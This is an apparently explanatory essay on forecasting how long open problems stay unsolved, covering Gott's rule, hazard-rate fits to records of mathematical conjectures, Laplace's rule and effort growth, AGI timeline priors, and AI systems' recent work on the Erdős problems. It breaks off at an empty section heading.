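A Pareto distribution with α = 1 has this property: its median remaining time always equals the age. The rule is one version of the Lindy effect. Another version sets the *expected* remaining time equal to the age, and Ord points out that the two are incompatible, because the second requires α = 2. More generally, if the expected remaining time is always *a* times the age, the hazard rate must be (1 + 1/*a*) / t, which makes the distribution a power law. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) derives the same result for signals from other civilizations.

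Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that Gott's reasoning fails as soon as the observer knows the age. Half of the dogs in a large sample are in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't give a 12-year-old dog an even chance of reaching 24, because its chance depends on how long dogs live. For each of six dogs over ten years old, Caves offered to bet Gott $1,000, at two-to-one odds in Gott's favor, that the dog would not reach twice its age. Gott declined, and Caves would have won all six bets.

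Caves criticizes the rule, but he shows that it is correct if the forecaster's prior density for the total duration T is proportional to 1/T², which is the case when nothing about the phenomenon suggests a time scale. Gott says that the rule is most useful where there are no actuarial data. An open conjecture, unlike a dog, has no natural lifespan, so the rule suits it better. But the records of older conjectures are a kind of actuarial data, and a forecaster who has them should use them.

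The computer scientists Richard Lipton and Ken Regan noticed that records of how long mathematical conjectures stay open seem to contradict Gott's rule. In *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* (2019), they compare the rule with a constant hazard rate of 0.01 a year, which Hisano and Sornette had fitted to a list of conjectures. Under Gott's rule, a conjecture that has been open for 87 years has a 75 percent chance of staying open for at least another 29. Under the constant rate, the chance is 0.99²⁹, just below 75 percent, and the gap widens for older conjectures. A rate of 0.02 fits better once the quickly solved conjectures are gone, and the conflict then starts at 43 years. For a conjecture open for 100 years, the chance of staying open for another 50 is 66.7 percent under Gott's rule and 36.4 percent under the 0.02 rate. Lipton and Regan conclude that at least one of the two arguments must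 be invalid.

The ages of 87 and 43 depend on their 75 percent threshold. With a 50 percent threshold, the conflict with the 0.01 rate starts at 69 years. For young conjectures, the disagreement is in the opposite direction, as the table shows. Its fourth column uses a gamma mixture with α = 2 and β = 100, in which each conjecture has its own constant rate and the expected time to solve a new conjecture is 100 years.

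| Age of the conjecture | Constant rate of 0.01 | Constant rate of 0.02 | Mixture of constant rates | Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 61% | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| 100 years | 61% | 36% | 64% | 67% |
| 300 years | 61% | 36% | 79% | 86% |

*Chance that the conjecture stays open for at least 50 more years*

Mixing conjectures with different hazard rates removes most of the conflict for old conjectures, even though each one's rate is constant. The contradiction arises only if every conjecture has the same rate, known in advance, because then a conjecture's age gives no information about its rate.

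Gott's rule also assumes that the observer arrives at a random moment, which researchers often don't. Lipton heard of the P versus NP problem (whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve) within months of its precise statement in 1971. If that had been a random moment in the problem's life, the chance that it would still be unsolved in 2019 would have been about 0.1 percent. Gott himself excludes such cases, giving the example of a wedding guest, who should not use the rule to forecast how long the marriage will last.

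### Ignorance or the research process?

A heavy tail can come from a forecaster's uncertainty about how hard a problem is, or from the way research works. Suppose some problems are harder than others, but each has a constant chance of being solved per year. A problem then gets no harder as it ages, but the forecaster has more reason to think it was hard from the start. In Ord's terms, survival is evidence of robustness but does not cause it.

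More knowledge shortens this kind of tail. In the 55-year example, an expert who could tell the two types of problem apart would forecast 10 years for one and 100 for the other, and would never need to revise either forecast as the problem aged. In the backtracking example, a programmer can know everything about the puzzle and still face a heavy tail, because the tail comes from the search method. Restarts remove it, while further study of the puzzle helps only if it leads to better early choices.

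Waiting times alone are not enough to tell the two explanations apart. Economists have the same problem with unemployment, where people become less likely to find a job the longer they have been out of work. *Duration Dependence and Heterogeneity* (2023) explains that this pattern would appear if the most employable people found jobs first, and equally if everybody started out the same and long unemployment itself lowered their chances.

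Ord suggests repeating experiments on a single object to tell whether a heavy tail comes from variety among objects or arises within each one. The two sets of repeated runs described above give opposite answers. For the language models, the tail came from the variety of problems, while for the backtracking program it appeared within a single puzzle. The language-model result is weaker evidence about research than it looks, because each attempt was an independent fresh start, and independent attempts with a fixed success rate always give an exponential curve. We can learn little from this about a mathematician who spends 20 years on one line of attack.

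Researchers can observe the wait for a conjecture's solution only once, so they need substitutes for repetition, such as changes in outside conditions. *The Informativeness of Estimation Moments* (2019), a paper on statistical estimation, shows in a simulated example that variables that change during the wait help identify how the hazard rate itself changes with time, while a fixed variable does not.

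Applied to research, this would mean comparing two conjectures that are both 50 years old and get equal attention today, but one of which many researchers also worked on for a decade in the past. If problems differ in difficulty, that conjecture has resisted more effort, so it is probably harder and its hazard rate should now be lower. If the hazard rate depends only on age and present attention, the two should be equally likely to be solved next year. Finding a lower rate would not settle which explanation is right, because the earlier researchers may also have used up the best ideas.

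Expert ratings of difficulty, made when a problem is new, would help separate those two explanations. Researchers could group conjectures by these ratings and check whether the hazard rate still falls with effort within each group. If it doesn't, the tail came from differences in difficulty that specialists could already see. If it does, either the good ideas run out or specialists judge difficulty poorly, and the forecaster faces a heavy tail in both cases.

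## What do the records of mathematical conjectures show?

Mathematical conjectures are a good place to look for heavy tails, because they usually have a publication date and it is normally clear when somebody has proved or refuted one. The researchers who first studied this record hoped to use it to forecast when someone would solve the P versus NP problem.

Arbesman and Courtland (2010), writing in *New Scientist*, used the distribution of waiting times for 18 solved problems to estimate a roughly 50 percent chance that P versus NP would be solved by 2024. Two important objections followed. A reader commented on the magazine's website that they had counted only solved problems. A few weeks later, a longer criticism in the magazine argued that no single distribution can cover centuries in which the number of mathematicians grew and their tools improved.

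### Solved and open conjectures

Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, repeated the exercise with more data. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and dropped 16 whose dates they could not establish. Mathematicians had settled 60 of the remaining 144 by January 2012.

An open conjecture gives only partial information. If it is 80 years old, its time to solution is more than 80 years, but nobody knows by how much. Statisticians call such an observation *censored*. Hisano and Sornette drew one survival curve for the waiting times of the solved conjectures and another for the ages of the open ones. They then linked the two with a result from probability theory, the Palm–Khinchin relation, which applies when new conjectures arrive at a steady rate:

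S_open(t) = λ · ∫ S_solved(u) du, from u = t to infinity

Here λ is one divided by the average time to solution. If the two curves are identical, the only function that satisfies the equation is the exponential e^(−λt), which would suggest a constant hazard rate.

But conjectures do not arrive at a steady rate. The number of new ones on the list grew by about 2 percent a year between 1850 and 2000, which means that it tripled every 55 years. Hisano and Sornette put this down to the growing number of mathematicians. A conjecture can only have a 200-year wait on a list made in 2012 if somebody posed it by 1812, and at 2 percent growth there were about two new conjectures in 1812 for every hundred in 2012. If f(t) is the density of the time to solution, then:

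number of solved conjectures with a wait of t ∝ f(t) · e^(−0.02t)

number of open conjectures of age t ∝ S(t) · e^(−0.02t)

The list will therefore contain few long waits, however heavy the true tail is. Hisano and Sornette's bound is that the frequency of waits on the list must fall with their length at least as fast as an exponential with a rate of 0.02.

The same formulas show that counting only solved problems is misleading. Suppose every conjecture has a constant hazard rate of 0.01 per year, so the average time to solution is 100 years. If the list grew at 2 percent a year, the solved conjectures would have waited only 33 years on average.

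When Hisano and Sornette plotted their data, the curve for the open conjectures lay above the bound, which should be impossible. They concluded that the list was missing many conjectures with medium-length waits. After they removed every wait and age under 20 years, both curves lay on the bound, apart from the four largest values. They took this as confirmation that the true distribution is close to exponential.

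The match is weaker evidence than they suggest. With a constant hazard rate of 0.01, both curves should fall at 0.03 a year, 0.02 from the growth of the list and 0.01 from solutions. A fall of only 0.02 is closer to what a heavy tail would produce, although gaps in the list could have the same effect. *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* treats 0.02 as a better-fitting yearly chance of solution, but 0.02 is the rate at which the list grew. The conflict that Lipton and Regan found with Gott's rule therefore holds only at the lower rate of 0.01.

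### Four distributions that fit about equally well

Hisano and Sornette simulated the whole history of the list to estimate the true distribution. Their program created conjectures at a rate that grew by 2 percent a year and gave each one a random time to solution. They tried four families of distribution: the light-tailed exponential and inverse Gaussian, the heavy-tailed lognormal, and the Burr type III, which is also heavy-tailed and has a power-law tail. They adjusted each to match the two survival curves and the ratio of solved to open conjectures, which was 42 to 80 after they removed the short waits.

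The light-tailed families fitted slightly better, but the differences were not significant. Hisano and Sornette wrote that it was nearly impossible to tell which distribution was better with so little data, and chose the exponential because it was the simplest. The best-fitting exponential had a rate of 0.01 a year.

That rate follows almost entirely from the number of open conjectures. With 2 percent growth and a constant hazard rate of 0.01, two thirds of the list should be open at any time, and 80 of the 122 conjectures, or 66 percent, are open. Other distributions can match this share. The table compares the exponential with a heavy-tailed gamma mixture of the kind described earlier, which gives the same share when α = 2 and β = 170 years.

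| | Constant rate of 0.01 | Gamma mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the list still open | 67% | 67% |
| Open conjectures over 100 years old, out of 84 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Solved conjectures that took over 100 years, out of 60 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Chance that a 300-year-old conjecture stays open for another 100 years | 37% | 68% |

*Expected values on a list that grows by 2 percent a year*

Nobody could tell the two apart from a list of 144 conjectures, yet they give very different forecasts for an old problem.

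Since an exponential distribution is not heavy-tailed, the best-known dataset on conjectures does not by itself show that research times are heavy-tailed, but it does not show the opposite either. Hisano and Sornette say in their abstract that the data are too few, and the growth too strong, for a meaningful conclusion. They gave the journal version a more cautious title, *Challenges to the Assessment of Time-to-Proof of Mathematical Conjectures* (2013).

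Even without a heavy tail, the waits vary widely. With a constant rate of 0.01 per year, one conjecture in ten is resolved within 11 years and one in ten is still open after 230. Someone who knew the exact distribution still could not give a useful date for a single conjecture.

### The forecast for P versus NP

Hisano and Sornette gave P versus NP a 41 percent chance of being solved by 2024, and called the earlier estimate of 50 percent "rather optimistic". They say that the figure allows for growth in the number of mathematicians, but they do not print the calculation. It equals the chance that a problem posed in 1971 with a constant hazard rate of 0.01 would be solved within 53 years:

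1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) ≈ 41%

By 2012, however, the problem had already survived 41 of those years, so with a constant hazard rate only the remaining 12 count:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 12) ≈ 11%

P versus NP is still open in December 2026. That would be unsurprising if the chance of a solution by then was 11 percent, and it is only weak evidence against a forecast of 41 or 50 percent, because it is a single case.

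### A survival curve for conjectures

A simpler way to handle open conjectures is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. At each age when somebody solved a conjecture, the estimator multiplies the survival function by:

1 − (number solved at that age) / (number still open just before that age)

An open conjecture counts in the denominator until it reaches its present age, then drops out. Suppose a list has five conjectures, two solved after 10 and 40 years and three still open at ages 20, 60 and 100. At 10 years, one of the five is solved, so the survival function drops to 4/5. At 40 years, one of the three that have lasted that long is solved, so it drops to 4/5 × 2/3, or 53 percent. Anyone who looked only at the two solved conjectures would conclude that every conjecture is solved within 40 years.

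In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal (2020) applied this method for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group had collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. An exponential with a half-life of 117 years, or a hazard rate of about 0.6 percent a year, fitted the curve closely.

This is better evidence for a constant hazard rate than Hisano and Sornette's matching curves, because growth in the number of new conjectures does not by itself distort a Kaplan–Meier curve. But the two studies give different rates, even though both started from Wikipedia. Hisano and Sornette's average wait of 100 years implies a half-life of 69 years, because the median of an exponential distribution is about 69 percent of its mean. The other study's half-life is 1.7 times as long.

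The far end of the curve is also weak evidence. The estimated share of open conjectures reaches zero at 750 years, the curve's last point. A Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero whenever the longest wait on the list ended in a solution, so one conjecture can determine where it ends. Bergal left this point out of the fit because the spreadsheet could not take the logarithm of zero. Bergal also warned that the later part of the curve, where a heavy tail would show, is based on little data.

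### Which conjectures people remember

Both studies depend on which conjectures reach a Wikipedia list. Hisano and Sornette suspect that the list leaves out many conjectures that took between a few years and a few decades to resolve. People record a conjecture when it has resisted many attempts or played an important role in mathematics, and few remember one that was resolved quickly.

These omissions make the typical wait look too long, and they can make a falling hazard rate look constant. In the earlier two-part pool, the overall hazard rate drops from 5.5 percent a year towards 1 percent. If problems become famous only after 30 years unsolved, about 94 percent of the famous ones are hard, and their overall rate is already down to 1.6 percent. Someone with a list of famous problems would miss most of the drop and see an almost constant rate. Counting each conjecture from the year it became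 well known, instead of the year somebody posed it, would reduce the error in the average, but neither study recorded that year.

Bergal suggests that people also remember old conjectures better if somebody has solved them. A question from 1750 that nobody answered may have been forgotten when its subject went out of fashion. If so, the lists are missing some of the longest waits as well as many of the shortest, and both gaps make a heavy-tailed distribution look more like an exponential. Bergal adds that recent solutions may be better remembered than older ones, which would make the hazard rate look too high and so shorten the estimated wait, unlike some of the other distortions.

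Growth in the number of mathematicians could also hide a falling hazard rate. If a growing number of people work on the harder conjectures that remain, their extra effort may roughly offset the decline. A constant observed rate is therefore compatible with conjectures that differ greatly in difficulty.

The longest waits are the clearest sign of a heavy tail in these records. About half a dozen solved conjectures depart clearly from Hisano and Sornette's best model. Hisano and Sornette suggest that their assumption of smooth growth may be to blame, since the world's population did not grow smoothly. According to Lipton and Regan, the exceptions include Fermat's Last Theorem and the honeycomb conjecture, which says that a hexagonal grid divides a surface into equal cells with the least total perimeter. Fermat's wait of about 357 years is not very strange if conjectures are solved at a constant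 rate of 0.01 per year, since about 3 percent would last that long. But the honeycomb conjecture was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. The chance of such a wait is about one in 700 million at the same constant rate, compared with about 0.6 percent under the gamma mixture in the table.

A single case like the honeycomb conjecture is enough to rule out one constant rate for every conjecture since antiquity. It is much weaker evidence about difficulty, because the conjecture may have gone centuries without a serious attempt. A few extreme cases also cannot show the shape of the tail.

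### A forecast made in advance

A researcher can avoid some of these problems by listing open conjectures now and waiting to see how many are resolved, so that hindsight doesn't influence which ones are listed. Sempere began such a test in November 2022 with 206 open conjectures, described in *An in-progress experiment to test how Laplace’s rule of succession performs*. The conjectures came from Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems in mathematics, excluding those with too little written about them to trace a date or a solution.

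The test uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the probability of an event from its past record alone. After S successes in T trials, the chance of success in the next trial is:

(S + 1) / (T + 2)

Sempere treats each year as a trial. A conjecture that has been open for n years has had no successes, so its chance of solution in the next year is 1/(n + 2). For a conjecture that is 50 years old, this is about 1.9 percent. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure gives:

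Pr(still open after k more years) = (n + 1) / (n + 1 + k)

This is almost the same as Gott's rule, which gives n / (n + k), so the tail is again a power law.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, it gives a brand-new conjecture a 50 percent chance of being solved in its first year, which is far too high. Sempere suggests correcting this with *pseudo-counts*, which are imaginary past trials added to the record. Second, the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Epoch AI's *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule* illustrates this with a pandemic forecast based on yearly or daily data. The choice makes little difference for a 20-year-old conjecture, which has a 4.5 percent chance of being solved in the next year if each trial is a year and 4.7 percent if each is a month. As the trials get shorter, the formula approaches Gott's rule.

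Sempere simulated the outcome 10,000 times for each period. The table compares the results with the number of solutions expected among 206 conjectures if the hazard rate were constant.

| Years from November 2022 | Laplace's rule, average | Laplace's rule, 90% range | Laplace's rule, 98% range | Constant rate of 0.01 | Half-life of 117 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.7 | 6 to 16 | 4 to 18 | 6.1 | 3.6 |
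| 5 | 17.2 | 11 to 24 | 9 to 27 | 10.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 31.2 | 23 to 40 | 20 to 43 | 19.6 | 11.9 |

Laplace's rule predicts more solutions than either constant rate does, even though its tail is heavier, because many of the conjectures are young and the rule gives young conjectures a high chance of being solved.

The three-year period ended in November 2025, but Sempere does not appear to have published the result. A count would need a rule for partial solutions. For example, the Kakeya conjecture concerns the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved it for three dimensions in 2025, but it remains open in higher ones. Three years is also too short to distinguish the forecasts clearly, since six or seven solutions would fit both Laplace's rule and a constant rate of 0.01. Sempere proposed a quicker test, counting how many problems on the 2015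 version of the Wikipedia list have since been solved, but did not want to do it after compiling the first dataset.

The ranges in the table are probably also too narrow, because the simulation treats each conjecture as independent. A single new method can settle several conjectures at once, which makes the number of solutions vary more. For example, Grigori Perelman's proof of the geometrization conjecture also settled the Poincaré conjecture.

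The ages of the solved conjectures would be a better test of a heavy tail than the total number solved, since a constant rate of about 1.8 percent would give nearly the same three-year total as Laplace's rule. Under Laplace's rule, a 20-year-old conjecture has a 12.5 percent chance of being solved within three years, and a 200-year-old one has a 1.5 percent chance. Under a constant rate, the two chances are equal. If old and young conjectures on Sempere's list were solved equally often, that would count against a falling hazard rate, at least for famous problems.

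The later counts will be harder to interpret. AI systems solved several long-open problems in 2026, so the five-year total, due in November 2027, will partly reflect a change in how much effort mathematicians can bring to a problem. Laplace's rule doesn't account for this change, because its only input is the conjecture's age.

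## What changes when research effort keeps growing?

Laplace's rule counts each year that a conjecture stays open as one failed trial, whether ten people worked on it that year or ten thousand. If difficulty is an amount of effort, a better forecast would count effort instead of years. The two counts diverge when yearly effort grows, and the number of years needed to solve problems can stop being heavy-tailed even though the problems are as hard as before.

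Suppose that difficulty D follows a Pareto distribution with index α, and that researchers have already spent effort E₀ on a problem without solving it. The chance that it needs more than some larger total E is:

Pr(D > E) = (E₀ / E)^α

If cumulative effort grows exponentially, so that E = E₀ · e^(gt) after t years, then:

Pr(still open after t more years) = e^(−αgt)

When difficulty D follows a Pareto distribution, the time to solution is exponentially distributed, with a constant hazard rate of αg. The time to solution is ln(D/E₀) / g, and taking the logarithm of a Pareto variable removes its heavy tail. If difficulty is lognormal, the time to solution follows a truncated normal distribution, which has an even lighter tail.

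With α = 0.5, for example, a problem that is still unsolved has a 29 percent chance of being solved each time total effort doubles. The table shows how long each doubling takes under three assumptions about effort.

| Chance of a solution | Total effort needed, relative to effort so far | Wait if yearly effort is steady | Wait if effort grows 2% a year | Wait if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
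| 50% | 4 times | 300 years | 69 years | 15 months |
| 90% | 100 times | 9,900 years | 230 years | 4.2 years |
| 99% | 10,000 times | about 1 million years | 460 years | 8.4 years |

*Difficulty is Pareto with α = 0.5. The steady case assumes 100 years of work so far.*

These numbers are illustrations, not fits to data. The middle case has a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, the same rate that Hisano and Sornette fitted to conjectures, so their exponential fit is compatible with heavy-tailed difficulty. In the middle case, the average effort needed is infinite, but the average wait is 100 years. The matching rates don't show that α is 0.5, since an α of 0.25 with 4 percent growth would give the same rate.

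### The value of the next unit of work

Owen Cotton-Barratt, writing for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, starts from problems such as building an economical fusion reactor or proving the Goldbach conjecture, where nobody knows the difficulty even to the nearest factor of ten. He assumes that a problem has a threshold D, and is solved once people have spent D resources on it and not before. If D could plausibly lie anywhere between x and y, he suggests treating it as uniform on a logarithmic scale:

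Pr(solved by the time total effort reaches z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

If a problem's difficulty is spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, every doubling of effort has the same chance of solving it, as estimated before work begins. For a problem that needs between 1 and 10,000 researcher-years, that chance is about 7.5 percent, and the first ten researcher-years are as likely to solve it as the next ninety.

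That holds before work begins. After z units of failed effort, the chance that the next unit succeeds is:

1 / (z · ln(y/z)) for the logarithmic scale, and α / z for the Pareto

After 100 failed researcher-years, the chance that one more solves the problem is 0.22 percent under the first formula and 0.5 percent under the second, with α = 0.5. Both fall roughly in proportion to 1/z, so one more researcher adds less to an older problem. But a field whose total effort grows at rate g adds about g·z units in a year. Multiplying that by α/z gives αg again, because the extra work exactly offsets the falling value of each unit.

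Cotton-Barratt points out where his approximation fails. A project may include a lot of routine work that must be done before success is possible. There may also be a slow but certain method, which puts an upper limit on the difficulty. And researchers usually learn more than just that they have failed. Nobody expects another $100 to produce a fusion reactor today, because physicists can see that they aren't close. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models a solver who learns about a problem's difficulty by working on one approach.

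In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt extends the argument to a whole field. If the difficulty of the field's problems is spread evenly over several orders of magnitude and isn't strongly linked to their value, each doubling of the field's resources yields about the same benefit. Exponentially growing effort would then produce results at a steady rate, and outsiders could think the field was getting no better at its work.

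### What counts as a trial?

Cotton-Barratt credits the Pareto model to Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen, who had applied it to artificial general intelligence (AGI). But the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New Paper* describes a Pareto distribution over the time until people have a clear idea of how much progress remains before AGI. If effort is growing, long waits would be much shorter under a Pareto distribution over effort than under one over years.

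Tom Davidson made this choice explicit in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021). He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He took an outside view, basing his forecast on the inputs to AI research and the failure to build AGI by the end of 2020.

Laplace's rule, with one trial a year since the field began in 1956, gives a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson thought this too high, because of the rule's 50 percent chance for the first trial, and replaced that with a chance of 1/X, which he chose by considering how often ambitious technologies succeed when a serious research field is trying to build them. In his main version, after n failed trials:

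Pr(no success in the next k trials) = (X − 1 + n) / (X − 1 + n + k)

His central value for X is 300. After 64 years without success and with 16 more to come, the chance of no AGI by 2036 is 363/379, so the chance of AGI by then is about 4 percent.

Counting each year as one trial gives odd results when effort changes a lot. If people have been trying to automate their work since 5000 BC, there have been about 7,000 failed trials, and the chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 0.2 percent. Davidson therefore tried weighting each year by the world's population, which reduces the period before 1956 to 168 trials and raises the chance to 2.9 percent.

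For modern AI, Davidson prefers to define a trial as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years spent so far. He uses percentages because, like Cotton-Barratt, he is unsure of the required effort by several orders of magnitude. If the number of researchers grows at a constant rate, each year contains the same number of trials. Davidson took 4.3 percent a year, the historical growth of American research, as typical, and estimated from publication counts that AI research was growing at about 11 percent. One year of AI research therefore counts as about two and a half ordinary years. This gives more weight to both the past failures and the years ahead, and the net effect is to double the forecast to 8 percent.

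His third kind of trial is a 1 percent increase in the computing power used for the largest training run.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years in total | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power in the largest training run | 2% | 15% | 22% |

*Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020*

The 15 percent depends on when trials are assumed to begin, as well as on counting computing power. Davidson gave half the weight to versions in which trials began only recently, when computers became powerful enough to matter, so those versions ignore most of the earlier failures. With a 1956 start, his central figure was about 10 percent. He averaged the different versions, allowed a 10 percent chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8 percent overall, with a range of 1 to 18 percent.

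The derivation above assumed that α is known, and Davidson's method also shows why that assumption matters. He assumes that each 1 percent increase has a constant but unknown chance of success, so every failure lowers his estimate of that chance. With X = 300 and typical growth, the chance that AGI still hasn't been developed after 3,000 years is about 9 percent. That figure would be about 0.005 percent if the chance of success per increase were known to be 1/300. Steady growth turns heavy-tailed difficulty into an exponential wait only if the forecaster knows α. If α is uncertain, the forecast wait is heavy-tailed again, for the same reason as in Ord's mixture of hazard rates.

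The exponent α can be measured when a solver can attempt many problems many times. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to the success rates of individual problems, including the share of problems with no successes. In tests on artificial data, this method estimated α with about a tenth of the error of extending the overall success curve. No comparable data exist for human work on open conjectures.

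### How fast is AI effort growing?

According to the research group Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, it doubles about every nine months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. If α were 0.5 and effort on a problem grew 2.5-fold a year, the problem's half-life would be about 18 months. With 4.6-fold growth, it would be about 11 months.

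Davidson gave about equal weight to two spending scenarios, and the lower one already looks far too slow. In it, the largest training run of 2036 costs $100 million and computing is a hundred times cheaper than in 2020, which works out to about 6.5 × 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ to train Grok 4, released in 2025. A forecaster using that scenario would have expected those trials to take 16 years, but most of them happened in five. The higher scenario, with a $100 billion run, is a thousand times larger and still far off.

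A new source of effort can also have little visible effect at first. Suppose mathematicians have put 1,000 researcher-years into a conjecture, and AI systems now add the equivalent of 10 in the first year, tripling every year after that. With α = 0.5, and ignoring further human work, the chance of a solution in a given year, if the conjecture is still open, is 0.5 percent in the first year, 1.5 percent in the second, 10 percent in the fourth and 31 percent in the sixth. The conjecture has an even chance of being solved within six years, but anyone extrapolating from the first two would expect it to stay open for several decades. Forecasts that ignore growing effort can therefore put a solution much too late, whereas missing steps lead forecasts to put it too early.

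### When growth in effort does not help

Growth in total research effort shortens the wait only for problems that get some of the added effort. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five AI developers with the most computing power probably had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Recommender systems and other commercial uses took much of the rest. A single conjecture gets a tiny share of total effort, if any, and the amount it gets may grow much faster than the total or stay at zero.

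More effort may also find nothing new. If a fraction π₀ of problems cannot be solved by any amount of the effort available, the survival function becomes:

S(t) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) · e^(−αgt)

With π₀ = 0.2 and growth of 2 percent a year, the median wait rises from 69 to 98 years, and the chance of a solution never reaches 90 percent. Mathematics may contain problems that can never be solved, because some statements can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, derive the same kind of ceiling for language models that repeatedly attempt a set of problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer levels off at 1 − π₀. They add that a correct answer is useless if nobody can recognize it. When the system picks its most common answer, further attempts can make a wrong choice more likely. Proof-checking software avoids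 this error in mathematics, but most research questions have no such checker.

Duplicated work has a milder effect. If doubling the number of researchers produces only 1.4 times as much distinct work, because they try the same ideas, distinct work grows at half the rate of the number of researchers, and the 69-year half-life becomes 139 years.

Growth can also stop. Epoch AI calculates that if the leading developers come to use most of the world's AI chips, keeping up fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the economy. If yearly effort in the tripling example stayed at today's level, the median wait would rise only from 15 months to 2.7 years. But the time needed for a 90 percent chance of a solution would rise from 4.2 years to about 90 years, because the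 wait follows a power law again once effort stops growing. A forecast that gives only a median would leave out almost all of this difference.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower growth in computing power would delay one AI forecast. The forecast uses the time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of how long a software task AI can complete, judged by how long the task takes people. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon at 50 percent reliability doubled about every seven months. The paper's model makes the horizon's growth rate proportional to that of computing power, so halving one halves the other. If the trend continued, AI would reach one-month tasks in 2029. Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, it would reach them in 2033. At 80 percent reliability, the delay would be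 seven years.

The model assumes that computing power, not researchers' labor, limits progress, which rules out AI speeding up its own development by writing better software. The evidence for the model is modest. Within two families of AI models, the time horizon rose with training compute at a roughly constant rate on a logarithmic scale, with some flattening at the top. The two dates, four years apart, come from the same model of AI progress with different forecasts of how much computing power OpenAI will buy, so the gap does not depend on any disagreement about how hard one-month tasks are.

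## What has AI work on open problems shown about their difficulty?

A mathematician attempts only a few famous problems in a career and rarely publishes the failures. Records of conjectures show how long each problem stayed open, but not how much work went into it. In 2025 and 2026, researchers began to run a single AI system on hundreds of open problems at once, often with the same budget for each. These runs show which problems the system solved with a known amount of effort and which it did not.

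### The Erdős problems

Most of this evidence comes from questions that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed in papers and letters, offering cash prizes for some. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting them on a website in 2023. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, he hoped that modern methods would clear up the obscure ones and leave "a core of interesting, difficult problems".

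| Date | Problems on the site | Solved | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 |
| Late January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 |

Between October and August, the number of solved problems rose by 145, but the number of open ones fell by only 33 because Bloom kept adding problems.

On the site, "open" means little more than that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none. In *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, Sawhney and Sellke (2025) describe using the model to find published solutions to ten problems that the site did not list as solved. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped to reclassify about 100 problems as solved, mostly by searching the literature.

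In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a larger test, using its research agent, Aletheia, on all 700 problems then marked open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that Aletheia's built-in checker kept 212 answers as possibly correct. Mathematicians could give a definite verdict on 200 of these and found 137 fundamentally flawed. The other 63 were technically correct, but 50 of them answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, often because of an ambiguous definition or a mistake in the written statement.

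That left 13 problems. Eight already had published solutions. Aletheia's answers to the other five appeared to be new, though three settled only part of the problem. The team had counted nine new solutions until it searched the literature more thoroughly. Its experts judged that none of the five would merit a research paper by itself, and concluded that these problems had stayed open "through obscurity rather than difficulty".

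Some of the dates are misleading about how long a problem took to solve. A 1981 paper answered problem 1089 in a passing remark, apparently without its authors realizing it. Marshall Hall published a counterexample to problem 707 in 1947, decades before Erdős posed the problem.

### Fifty years open, but how many years of work?

The mathematician Terence Tao keeps a public record of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. In it he warns that the problems vary in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that people have never seriously studied many of the easier ones, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*. If an AI system solves a problem that was open for 50 years, the problem probably stayed open because hardly anyone had tried to solve it.

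In the effort model from the previous section, suppose that difficulty follows a Pareto distribution with α = 0.5, and that two problems have both been open for 50 years. One has received two weeks of work and the other 100 researcher-years. One more month of work has a 42 percent chance of solving the first and a 0.04 percent chance of solving the second. A forecaster who knew only their ages would give them the same odds. The 42 percent is only an illustration. The real screenings had far lower success rates, so either most of the open Erdős problems are hard as well as neglected, or an AI run achieves much less than a month of a mathematician's work.

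In *Terence Tao*, an interview by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Tao compared the problems to a mountain range in the dark, with some walls three feet high and others a mile high, and AI tools to machines that can jump two meters. The tools quickly solved the easiest problems, about fifty, almost all of which had basically no literature. Then AI stopped solving problems on its own, although Tao knew of three attempts to run leading models on every problem. He expected a few more to be solved with the next big advance in the models.

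### The hard end of the list

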